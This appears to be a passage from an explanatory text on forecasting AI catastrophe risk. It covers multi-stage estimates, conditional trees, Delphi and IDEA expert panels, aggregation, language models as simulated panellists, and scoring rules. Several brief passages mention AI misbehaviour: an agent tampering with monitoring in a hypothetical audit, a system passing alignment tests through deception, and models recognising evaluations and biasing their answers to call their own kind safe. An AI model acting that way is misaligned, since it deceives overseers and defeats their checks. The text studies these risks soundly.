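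In a passage that *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that Silver had probably gone wrong by judging the later stages using his original view of Trump. Yudkowsky thought Silver should have imagined what he would believe about a candidate who had already won the earlier stages. The broader complaint, according to the same piece, is that anyone can make almost any claim look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

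Nate Soares, who led the same institute at the time, applied the objection to AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He pointed out that a person who feels unsure about each of n steps tends to end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

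He argued that the probabilities of later steps should often be close to 100%. If the world has already passed several stages on the way to disaster, a common cause, such as governments that respond badly to every warning, probably explains this and would make the remaining stages likely too. Carlsmith found part of this persuasive and replied that he had been thinking of raising his probability of disempowerment, because worlds that suffer a trillion dollars of damage may be much closer to losing control altogether.

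Multiplying the steps' probabilities also leaves out catastrophes that don't follow the listed path. Someone might release a dangerous agent by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity despite little incentive to. Carlsmith accepted that his 5% was therefore a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. He would have added a percentage point or two for the missing routes. His total also excludes cases where people use obedient AI to do terrible things.

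The forecasters' own answers show some sign of the bias. One reviewer, who raised the multiple-stage problem, gave 65% overall, but their six probabilities multiply to 44%. Soares gave 77% using three steps and 69% using six. The superforecasters' 1% was also higher than the product of their medians. This evidence is inconclusive because the direct estimates may include routes that the steps leave out, and Soares chose his numbers quickly.

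Carlsmith replies that some outcomes really require many things to happen. Suppose someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. It would be a mistake to give the whole prediction a moderate probability to correct for how unlikely it looks when its parts are listed. He also restated his argument in three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again reached about 5%. This is weak evidence against the bias, since he already knew his earlier answer and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

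The opposite error is also possible. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* considers estimates built from several events, any one of which would be enough to produce the outcome. Someone who gives each of ten independent routes to disaster a 10% probability will get a 65% chance of disaster overall. Slightly overestimating each route would inflate that total, just as underestimating each step in a chain makes the product too low.

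### Listing the steps to success

Carlsmith also rewrote his argument in positive terms, so that humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of his six steps fails to happen. The result was 95%, as it had to be, because he had only turned the same calculation around. Soares proposed listing what humanity needs in order to survive. His illustration had three requirements:

- at least 20 years to prepare: 50%
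- a fairly easy alignment problem: 75%
- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently: 60%

Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares used these numbers, which were not his own estimates, to show that moderate uncertainty about each step produces a low chance of catastrophe when the list describes failure, and a low chance of survival when it describes success.

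Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three. For example, a fairly easy problem might not need 20 years. Suppose meeting all three requirements guarantees survival, and humanity also survives in half of the worlds where at least one is missing. The chance of survival is then 22.5% plus half of 77.5%, or about 61%. The estimate depends heavily on whether the listed requirements are necessary.

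Someone estimating alignment success could make both lists and compare them. If the probabilities multiply to 5% for failure and 22.5% for success, the other 72.5% is unaccounted for. Some of it may belong to successes or failures that neither list includes, and some may come from step probabilities that are too low.

The probability that alignment succeeds depends a lot on how many developers have to achieve it. One of Carlsmith's reviewers thought his framing led people to ask whether a particular system would take over, when they should also ask how humanity could reach a point where nobody releases such a system. Every developer has to be careful if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, but a single failure matters much less if well-behaved systems can contain a dangerous one.

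### Forecasts that assume a scenario

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another occurs. For example, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, would exist by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that, if it did, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives a 2.4% chance that AGI will exist by 2070 and then cause such a catastrophe by 2200.

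The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, asks computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers for repeated forecasts. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists considered a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

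| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These probabilities differ from the probability of alignment failure because they include mass killing by people who use obedient AI and exclude a permanent loss of control in which few people die. The same experts gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. So they did not expect most such events to become global catastrophes.

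To obtain a single probability for 2100, we have to weight each scenario by its own chance:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × 2% + P(moderate) × m + P(rapid) × 10%

Here m is the probability of catastrophe under moderate progress, which presumably lies between 2% and 10%. One possible set of weights comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), in which the surveyed economists gave slow progress 38.6% on average, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. With these weights, the overall probability of catastrophe is between 3.1% and 6.9%, depending on m. Earlier LEAP figures for the scenarios would be less suitable because they came from a question about how the panel itself would later vote.

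This range is only an illustration, because it combines one group's weights with another group's median forecasts. Even within one group, averaging the answers to each step before multiplying them can mislead, so it is better to calculate each expert's overall probability first and then average. Suppose one expert gives a 40% probability of rapid progress and a 20% probability of catastrophe if progress is rapid, while another gives 10% and 2%. Their individual products are 8% and 0.2%, which average 4.1%. Multiplying their average answers gives 2.75%.

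Asking each person for an overall probability as well lets researchers check their answers, because the overall probability must fall between the person's lowest and highest conditional forecasts. Karger and colleagues checked participants' economic forecasts for inconsistencies and invited participants to correct them. They also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from capable AI, and less because they expected different rates of progress.

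### Why a condition is not a cause

LEAP's experts gave a median risk of 10% for a world that turned out to have rapid AI progress and 2% for one with slow progress. These worlds may differ in many ways besides the speed of progress, as Karger and colleagues warn about their own scenarios, so the medians don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%.

A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance of intense rivalry between countries, and progress is either slow or rapid. Progress is rapid in 90% of cases with rivalry and 10% of cases without it. Rivalry also makes countries careless, so the risk of catastrophe is 11% with rivalry and 1% without it, whatever the speed of progress.

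Among the rapid cases, nine in ten involve rivalry, so the risk is 90% × 11% + 10% × 1%, or 10%. Among the slow cases, only one in ten involves rivalry, so the risk is 10% × 11% + 90% × 1%, or 2%. These figures match LEAP's medians for 2100, yet in this example slowing AI down would not lower the risk, and governments would have to reduce the rivalry instead.

The panel's experts probably thought speed itself was dangerous. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But we can't tell from the two medians how much of the gap between them comes from speed. Researchers who want to know what a policy would do have to ask about the policy. For example, they could ask how high the risk would be if governments limited the pace of development and everything leading up to that decision stayed the same.

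### Conditional trees

Conditions can also link a distant outcome to something observable much sooner. In a conditional tree, each branch is a possible event, and forecasters estimate the probability of the final outcome both if the event happens and if it doesn't. The aim is to find the near-term events from which we would learn the most about the long run.

Consider an invented forecaster, Elena, who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She wonders how much she should change her mind if, by 2030, a developer has to spend millions of dollars shutting down an AI system that has been seeking power. She thinks this incident has a 60% chance of happening in worlds that are heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance in the others. She can picture 1,000 possible worlds:

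| | Incident by 2030 | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No catastrophe | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

If the incident happens, Elena is in one of the 240 worlds in the first column. Of those, 60 end in catastrophe, so her estimate should rise to 25%. If it doesn't happen, she is in one of the other 760 worlds, of which 40 end in catastrophe, so her estimate should fall to about 5.3%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by the chance that the incident does or doesn't happen, is her original 10%. A forecaster who would become more worried after an incident therefore has to become at least a little less worried without one.

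Elena's estimate would move by 7.2 percentage points on average. A far more alarming event that would raise her estimate to 60%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, would move it by just one point on average, because she would almost certainly learn only that it had not happened. A question is useful only if the event is both revealing and reasonably likely.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for such questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person how likely AI was to reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They then asked which events had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate, and turned the answers into 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event and how each possible answer would change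 their long-run forecast.

The more they expected a question's answer to change their minds, the more informative the question was rated. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One interview question was whether AI systems in any country would do something like freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Even the best question, about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffective response, scored only 6.3% of the maximum.

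Superforecasters found events involving visible harm more informative, while experts were more interested in advanced capabilities and whether alignment had worked. One question the experts valued was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. To count as aligned, a system had to do well on the best available alignment tests, and surveyed experts had to believe it was aligned. A system could meet both conditions through deception, so the answer could be falsely reassuring.

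The groups were small and chosen from opposite sides of the debate, with very worried experts and fairly sceptical superforecasters. Their different preferences may therefore reflect their existing views about AI risk more than their training. The measure also relies on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which may be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking whether the forecasters update as they expected as questions resolve in 2030.

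## Delphi panels and the IDEA protocol

Breaking a question into steps can show where experts disagree, but the organisers still have to decide what to do about it. Some experts may have misread the question, and others may know a fact their colleagues missed. A meeting could sort this out, but people in meetings often defer to whoever is most senior or sounds most certain. In a Delphi panel, experts exchange estimates and reasons anonymously. The IDEA protocol, a later variant, also lets them talk to each other.

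### What each step of a Delphi panel does

The organisers start by choosing the experts. People with different training and employers are less likely to all overlook the same thing. But experts who agree to spend weeks estimating AI risk may worry about it more than those who decline, and inviting more people of the same kind doesn't correct this bias.

Each expert then makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons. Working alone reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. Anonymity lets a doctoral student contradict a famous professor without knowing it. But it also means that a careless answer doesn't hurt anyone's reputation, a concern that Tetlock and colleagues raised about Tetlock's 2005 study of specialists.

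Next, a facilitator summarises the estimates and the main arguments for high and low answers, without naming who gave them. This lets everyone see evidence that only one person had. A poor summary can omit a good argument or make a weak one look popular.

The experts read the summary and revise their estimates. Anyone who misunderstood the question can correct the mistake, but others may move towards the group's median only because most of the group is near it. The median acts as a new anchor, and it can pull a dissenting expert just as strongly when that expert is right.

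The organisers need a rule for when to stop. They can fix the number of rounds or continue until the answers settle, and announcing the rule in advance prevents them from stopping when they like the result. Waiting for agreement is risky because it may never come. Debate did not produce it in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Each extra round also gives busy people another chance to drop out, and if the dissenters leave, the remaining answers look closer together although nobody has changed their mind. Even if the panellists do come to agree, their answer may be wrong because they share a mistaken assumption.

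Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

### The IDEA protocol and its four-part estimate

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the question and make private first estimates. They see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates with a formula.

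*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) distinguishes this mathematical aggregation from behavioural aggregation, in which a group talks until it agrees on an answer. IDEA includes the discussion but doesn't require agreement. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, say the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. A conversation does this better than a written summary because people can ask each other questions. But it also lets status and eloquence influence the experts again, and having them make their second estimates privately only partly removes that influence.

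For each quantity, an expert gives four numbers:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. their confidence, as a percentage, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values

Thinking about the extremes first makes experts consider how they could be wrong in both directions. The fourth number, how sure they are of their range, is meant to reduce overconfidence. People asked for a range they are 90% sure of tend to make it too narrow, so IDEA lets them choose the range first and then state their confidence in it.

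In the audit described earlier, five auditors check 100,000 tasks that an AI agent has carried out and count how often it broke its developer's published rules. An expert might give a best guess of 15 breaches and be 60% confident that the number will fall between 5 and 50. To compare this range with other experts' ranges, the organisers can rescale them all to a common confidence level, such as 80%. For this expert, they multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of about 2 to 62. This is a rough convention, and it assumes that the expert's 60% was honest and well judged.

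Auditors can count breaches, so they can check whether the true number fell inside the expert's range. They can't check a range for the probability of a single event this way. Suppose the expert gives the agent a 30% chance of passing the audit, with a range of 10% to 50%. The agent will either pass or fail, and neither result shows whether the "true" probability was inside the range. The range may still show how far the expert thinks new evidence could move the estimate, but nobody can check the confidence attached to it.

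### Five experts and three ways to combine them

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that the agent passes. To pass, it must break the rules in no more than 10 of the 100,000 tasks and never tamper with monitoring.

| Expert | First estimate | Second estimate | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 1% | 1% | Still expects at least one case of tampering in so many tasks |
| Hana | 30% | 20% | Had not thought about tampering, and finds Farid's argument partly convincing |
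| Ivo | 40% | 30% | Moved to the group's median without giving a reason |
| Kemi | 10% | 50% | Had thought that a single breach would fail the agent |
| Luis | 95% | 70% | Had not counted breaches that users trick the agent into |

Kemi and Luis corrected misunderstandings, and Hana learned something. Ivo may just have moved toward the middle of the group. We can tell these four changes apart only by reading the written reasons.

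The organisers can now combine the five answers into one in several ways that give each expert equal weight. The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the sum divided by five. For the geometric mean of odds, they convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). The second-round odds are 0.0101, 0.25, 0.429, 1 and 2.33. Their product is 0.00253, and the fifth root of that is 0.302. Converting these odds back into a probability gives 0.302/1.302, or 23.2%.

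| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Mean | 35.2% | 34.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 26.5% | 23.2% |

The median is a sensible choice when some extreme answers may be mistakes. It would have stayed at 30% even if Farid had answered one in a million. This insensitivity to extreme answers is also a weakness, because Farid may have a good reason for such a low number. The median also stayed the same between rounds, although four of the five experts changed their answers.

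If you instead think one of the five experts has the right probability but have no idea which, your own probability should be the mean, because you give each answer a one-in-five chance of being right. But one high answer can dominate the mean when the others are tiny. If four experts say 0.1% and the fifth says 20%, the mean is about 4%, which is far from any of their answers.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if the experts are weighing evidence competently and a very low answer reflects strong evidence. If Farid lowered his estimate from 1% to 0.1%, the mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall from 23.2% to 16.0%. It also handles new evidence consistently. If the experts learned something that doubled everyone's odds of success, the combined odds would double too, whether the organisers combined the answers before or after the update. The mean would give 51.0%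 if they combined first and 46.1% if they combined afterwards. But the geometric mean is vulnerable to overconfidence, and a single answer of 0% would make the panel's result 0%.

*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that the usual mathematical methods assume independent judgements. Experts who have spent an hour talking are no longer independent, and if Farid's argument has persuaded Hana, his evidence counts twice. When experts have separate evidence, the methods instead give it too little weight. If two people both start at 50% and each find different evidence that raises their estimate to 70%, someone who had seen both pieces of evidence should be at about 84%, yet all three methods give 70%.

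Organisers can also weight experts by past accuracy, though in practice one person often ends up with all the weight. They should choose a method before they see the answers, because in this example the choice alone moves the result from 23% to 34%. They should also publish the individual estimates, so that readers can try the other methods and see who dropped out. If Farid had dropped out before the second round, the mean would have been 42.5%.

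### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi panel with 272 members from 37 countries. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. The organisers invited 826 people, either directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues accept that these volunteers may be more concerned about AI than other experts.

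The panel considered 24 risks, ranging from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons, over the five years to 2030. For each risk in their own area of expertise, members divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The worst level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Members did this twice, first assuming the world carries on as usual and then assuming it makes "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. They also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were, and which groups were responsible for acting.

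The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, members saw everyone's comments, charts of the group's answers and a summary written by a language model. They could then change their ratings. Of the 272 members, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

Assuming the world carries on as usual, the panel gave an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development. If efforts are made to reduce the risks, that average falls to about 12%, and the average for misaligned AI falls by eight percentage points, to 9%. The main results compare these two scenarios, not the rounds, so they don't show how much the feedback changed the panel's estimates.

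Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus only on vulnerability and responsibility, which members rated from 1 to 5. Consensus required at least 90% of the answers to lie within one point of the median and a minimum share to match it exactly (over 60% according to the study's methods section, over 50% according to its supplement). Members reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. The rule may explain part of this difference, since a median of 5 means that at least half of the answers are 5.

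The organisers set no consensus threshold for severity, and members disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. Misalignment was among the more divisive risks because there are no past cases to start from. Some of the disagreement was about what they were estimating. The survey described misalignment as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". In the comments that members saw before the last round, one person argued that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from human values in the model. Another expected that by 2030 AI systems would complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and would be capable of sustained attacks on infrastructure.

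### Using IDEA to estimate the risk of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has used IDEA to ask experts how AI models' test scores relate to real-world harm. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can show that a model solves difficult hacking puzzles, but not how much more often criminals would succeed with its help.

In a pilot in early 2025, Murray and colleagues invited 20 cybersecurity experts to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted and seven answered all the questions, but the organisers later removed the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts considered a criminal group with a 25% chance of creating working malware on its own. For each of five puzzles of increasing difficulty, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest its AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes per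 puzzle to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

The organisers had split the experts into two groups so that everyone could contribute. These are the published answers for the fourth puzzle:

| | First estimates | Second estimates | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 51.7% to 58.3% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% | 33.5% to 33.0% |

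Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that neat, isolated puzzles were a poor guide to the messy work of building malware. Either group alone would have seemed to be converging on the answer. The sample is far too small to show that discussion generally has this effect, but the result illustrates why agreement within one panel is weak evidence of accuracy.

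Revisions can be hard to interpret. In Group B, one expert lowered an estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after talking to two people who had both said about 25%. The expert may have realised they had misread the question, or may have given in to the majority. Several participants also felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their estimate each time. Others wanted to know whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or only once, which the question did not specify.

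In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a larger method that SaferAI then built around IDEA. They divide a type of attack into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these for a world without AI assistance, then ask how AI of various abilities would change them. To check whether a reviewer would notice errors in the starting figures, they gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, though they tested only one reviewer.

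Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack and used a human panel for one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a range, a confidence level and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. Superforecasters led a discussion between the two rounds. Such an exercise can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

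The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no obvious limit. They also disagreed more as the AI became more capable and less like anything they had seen.

To combine the answers, a program repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that person's ranges and calculated the damage. Every expert had equal weight, as with the mean, and the program never multiplied one person's number of attackers by another's damage per attack. Murray and colleagues nevertheless advise against using the exact results to make decisions yet.

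### Language models as panellists

Nine kinds of attack require thousands of estimates, too many for human experts. For the other eight, the team gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the profiles of five different cybersecurity specialists and averaged or sampled from their answers. The team used only one round, since a second had made little difference in early trials. It also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware attack to compare them with the human panel. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities but expected smaller increases in quantities, and so a lower total risk. They were also more certain, especially about highly capable AI. Nobody knows which panel was more accurate, because the estimates concern attacks with AI models that did not exist yet.

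Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They took three benchmarks of hacking ability, hid the score of one AI agent at a time, and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' scores and descriptions. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, the correlation between estimated and real scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The estimates were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining scores.

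This is good evidence that the models can estimate benchmark scores, but weaker evidence that Delphi works with simulated experts, because the panellists in this test answered only once and without feedback. Their estimates also relied on prior information about particular agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. The panellists' ranges contained the real score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

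Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated studies with human experts. On the malware questions from SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's panel differed from Group A by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while Groups A and B differed by 16.6. Because the two groups disagreed so strongly, the panel's closeness to Group A is weak evidence that its estimates were accurate.

The second round also showed that the profiles add little variety. In the ransomware study, simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. The same profile running on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Five profiles on one model therefore resemble one expert answering five times, and their final agreement mostly reflects the procedure. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the spread in the first round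 and from disagreement between models. Human panels converge too, and in the same study the spread of the human experts' answers fell by about a quarter between rounds.

One clear advantage of simulated panels is that researchers can repeat them easily, whereas a human panel would have to reconvene. When the models gave oddly low estimates for ransom payments, Lorenz and Fritz read their reasoning and found an ambiguity. The instructions said that 30% of victims paid and that those who did paid $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but most panellists had started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

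### Whether anyone is an expert on such questions

Both kinds of panel assume that somebody has relevant knowledge. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports doubts about this from a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants thought that useful estimates require people who understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur, and that such people are rare. Jackson and colleagues expect them to become more common as experience with AI spreads. The participants discussed using superforecasters as a partial substitute, but did not settle whether superforecasters could judge something as technical as how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

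Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data. This problem is worse for alignment than for cybersecurity, where experts can start from records of thousands of attacks. Nobody has experience of aligning systems far more capable than people. A researcher may know today's training methods in detail and still have little idea whether they will work on those systems. An expert on alignment success is therefore someone who knows the arguments and the current evidence well, which may or may not lead to better probabilities.

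Language models do not solve this. Jackson and colleagues call it circular to estimate the risks of AI with the same kind of AI, and warn that more capable models may recognise when they are being evaluated and strategically bias their answers. Questions about alignment create a conflict of interest, because a misaligned model could have a reason to report that models like itself are safe.

### What a panel on alignment success would need

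None of these panels estimated the probability that alignment will succeed. The closest figure is the 9% that Saeri and colleagues' panel gave to a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2030 if the world makes pragmatic efforts to prevent one. The remaining 91%, like Carlsmith's 95%, is not a probability of success, and it includes futures in which misaligned systems cause $50 billion of damage. SaferAI's panels estimated the damage from criminals with full access to an AI model's abilities, and a model that obeyed a criminal perfectly would increase that damage.

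A panel on alignment success would first need a question that all its members understand in the same way. The organisers could test the wording by asking a few people to think aloud as they answer, as Saeri and colleagues did with six experts. The question would also have to be resolvable, and the panel would need separate questions about finding an alignment method and using it.

The panel should include people who train advanced models, people who test them for bad behaviour, and outsiders who do not share the field's assumptions. The organisers should publish how many people declined. They should also run at least two panels that have no contact with each other, because SaferAI's pilot would have looked much more conclusive with only one group. Another group could revise its estimates without seeing anyone else's, which would show how much people change their minds just by thinking again.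 If each of these three groups had ten people, and experts accepted at the same rate as in the ransomware study, the organisers would need to invite about 143 experts.

For each round, the organisers should publish every estimate with its reasons, including those of people who later left. Readers would then know what the experts believed and why, but not how good their judgement was. To get some evidence of that, the organisers would have to add questions on related subjects whose answers they already know or will know soon.

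## Proper scoring rules and weighting experts by past accuracy

Once the answers to such questions are known, the organisers need a formula to score each expert's probabilities. Brier wanted one that gave forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. Statisticians call a formula a proper scoring rule if forecasters expect their best score when they report their true probabilities. The two best-known examples are the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

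### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let p be the stated probability of an event, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Brier score = (p − x)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happens, or −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Lower scores are better on both measures. Some tournaments add the squared gap for "no" to the squared gap for "yes", which doubles the Brier score and is why the superforecasters' results use a 0-to-2 scale.

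To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a chance q but reports p. The score they expect is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecaster's report, p. The other term is zero when p equals the forecaster's actual belief, q, and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting q.

The expected logarithmic score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), where lower is better. Its derivative with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected score is best at p = q.

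Absolute error, a seemingly simpler choice, is the distance between p and x. Its expected value is q + (1 − 2q)p, which keeps falling as p falls whenever q is below 50%. The table shows what a forecaster who believes the chance is 25% can expect from four reports.

| Report | Absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.250 | 0.250 | Infinite |
| 10% | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.655 |
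| 25% | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.562 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Under absolute error, this forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0%, and someone who believes the probability is 75% gets it by reporting 100%. Everyone on a panel graded this way would seem certain.

The two proper rules differ most in how they treat a confident mistake.

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
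|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets almost the worst possible Brier score, and would have scored only 0.02 worse by saying 0.01%. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for saying 0.01% is twice the penalty for saying 1%. This difference matters for forecasts of catastrophe, where experts often disagree about whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

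The rules also differ in how they penalise small errors. Saying 1% when the true chance is 5% worsens the Brier score by 0.0016 on average, exactly as much as saying 54% when the true chance is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the average penalty for the first error is about 13 times larger than for the second. An insurer would probably also consider the first error worse, since it understates a risk fivefold. But a single forecast of 0% can ruin an otherwise excellent record under the logarithmic score, so organisers who use it usually need to forbid forecasts of 0% and 100%.

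### Quantities and dates

Experts often forecast a number instead of a yes or no. They might state a value that they think the truth has a 90% chance of falling below. The pinball score, a proper scoring rule for such forecasts, gives a penalty of 0.9 for each unit by which the truth exceeds the stated value and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Suppose an auditor's 90% value for the number of rule breaches is 50. The penalty is 9 if there are 60 breaches and 1 if there are 40. The larger penalty for underestimates gives the auditor a reason to choose a value that the truth will rarely exceed.

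Organisers can score a forecast of a date by turning it into several yes-or-no questions. Someone might give an AI milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by 2030 and 80% by 2035. If it arrives in 2029, the three Brier scores are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.11. Organisers should grade each date as it passes, whether or not the milestone has arrived. If they waited for the milestone, they could not score people who had predicted it too early until it arrived, which might never happen.

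### What makes up a Brier score

Brier scores combine several things that a reader may want to know separately. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe a way of separating them that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = base-rate part + miscalibration − discrimination

If a share b of all the events happened, the base-rate part is b(1 − b), the score a forecaster would have received by giving every event the probability b. For the other two parts, we group the forecasts by their stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and b.

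Here is the calculation for Ben, the invented forecaster who said either 95% or 5% about ten events, four of which happened.

| Ben's forecast | Events | Share that happened | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 75% | (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.0400 | (0.75 − 0.40)² = 0.1225 |
| 5% | 6 | 16.7% | (0.05 − 0.167)² = 0.0136 | (0.167 − 0.40)² = 0.0544 |
| Average per event | 10 | 40% | 0.0242 | 0.0817 |

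The base-rate part is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so Ben's Brier score is 0.2400 + 0.0242 − 0.0817 = 0.1825. Ana said 40% every time, so she has no miscalibration and no discrimination, and she scores 0.24. If Ben had corrected his forecasts to 75% and 16.7%, he would have scored 0.158.

The base-rate part depends on the questions, not the forecaster. In a tournament about rare accidents, 2% of which happen, someone who forecasts 2% every time scores 0.0196 without being able to tell a dangerous situation from a safe one. Ben's score is more than nine times worse, yet he showed more skill. Two forecasters' Brier scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions.

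Merkle and Hartman add that this method suits repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. A tournament that mixes elections, disease counts and share prices has no meaningful base rate. The organisers could change the base rate by asking whether an AI agent will fail an audit instead of whether it will pass. Everyone's total score would stay the same, but the three parts would change. Merkle and Hartman suggest repeating the calculation with the possible answers grouped in different ways and averaging the results.

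### How many questions a comparison needs

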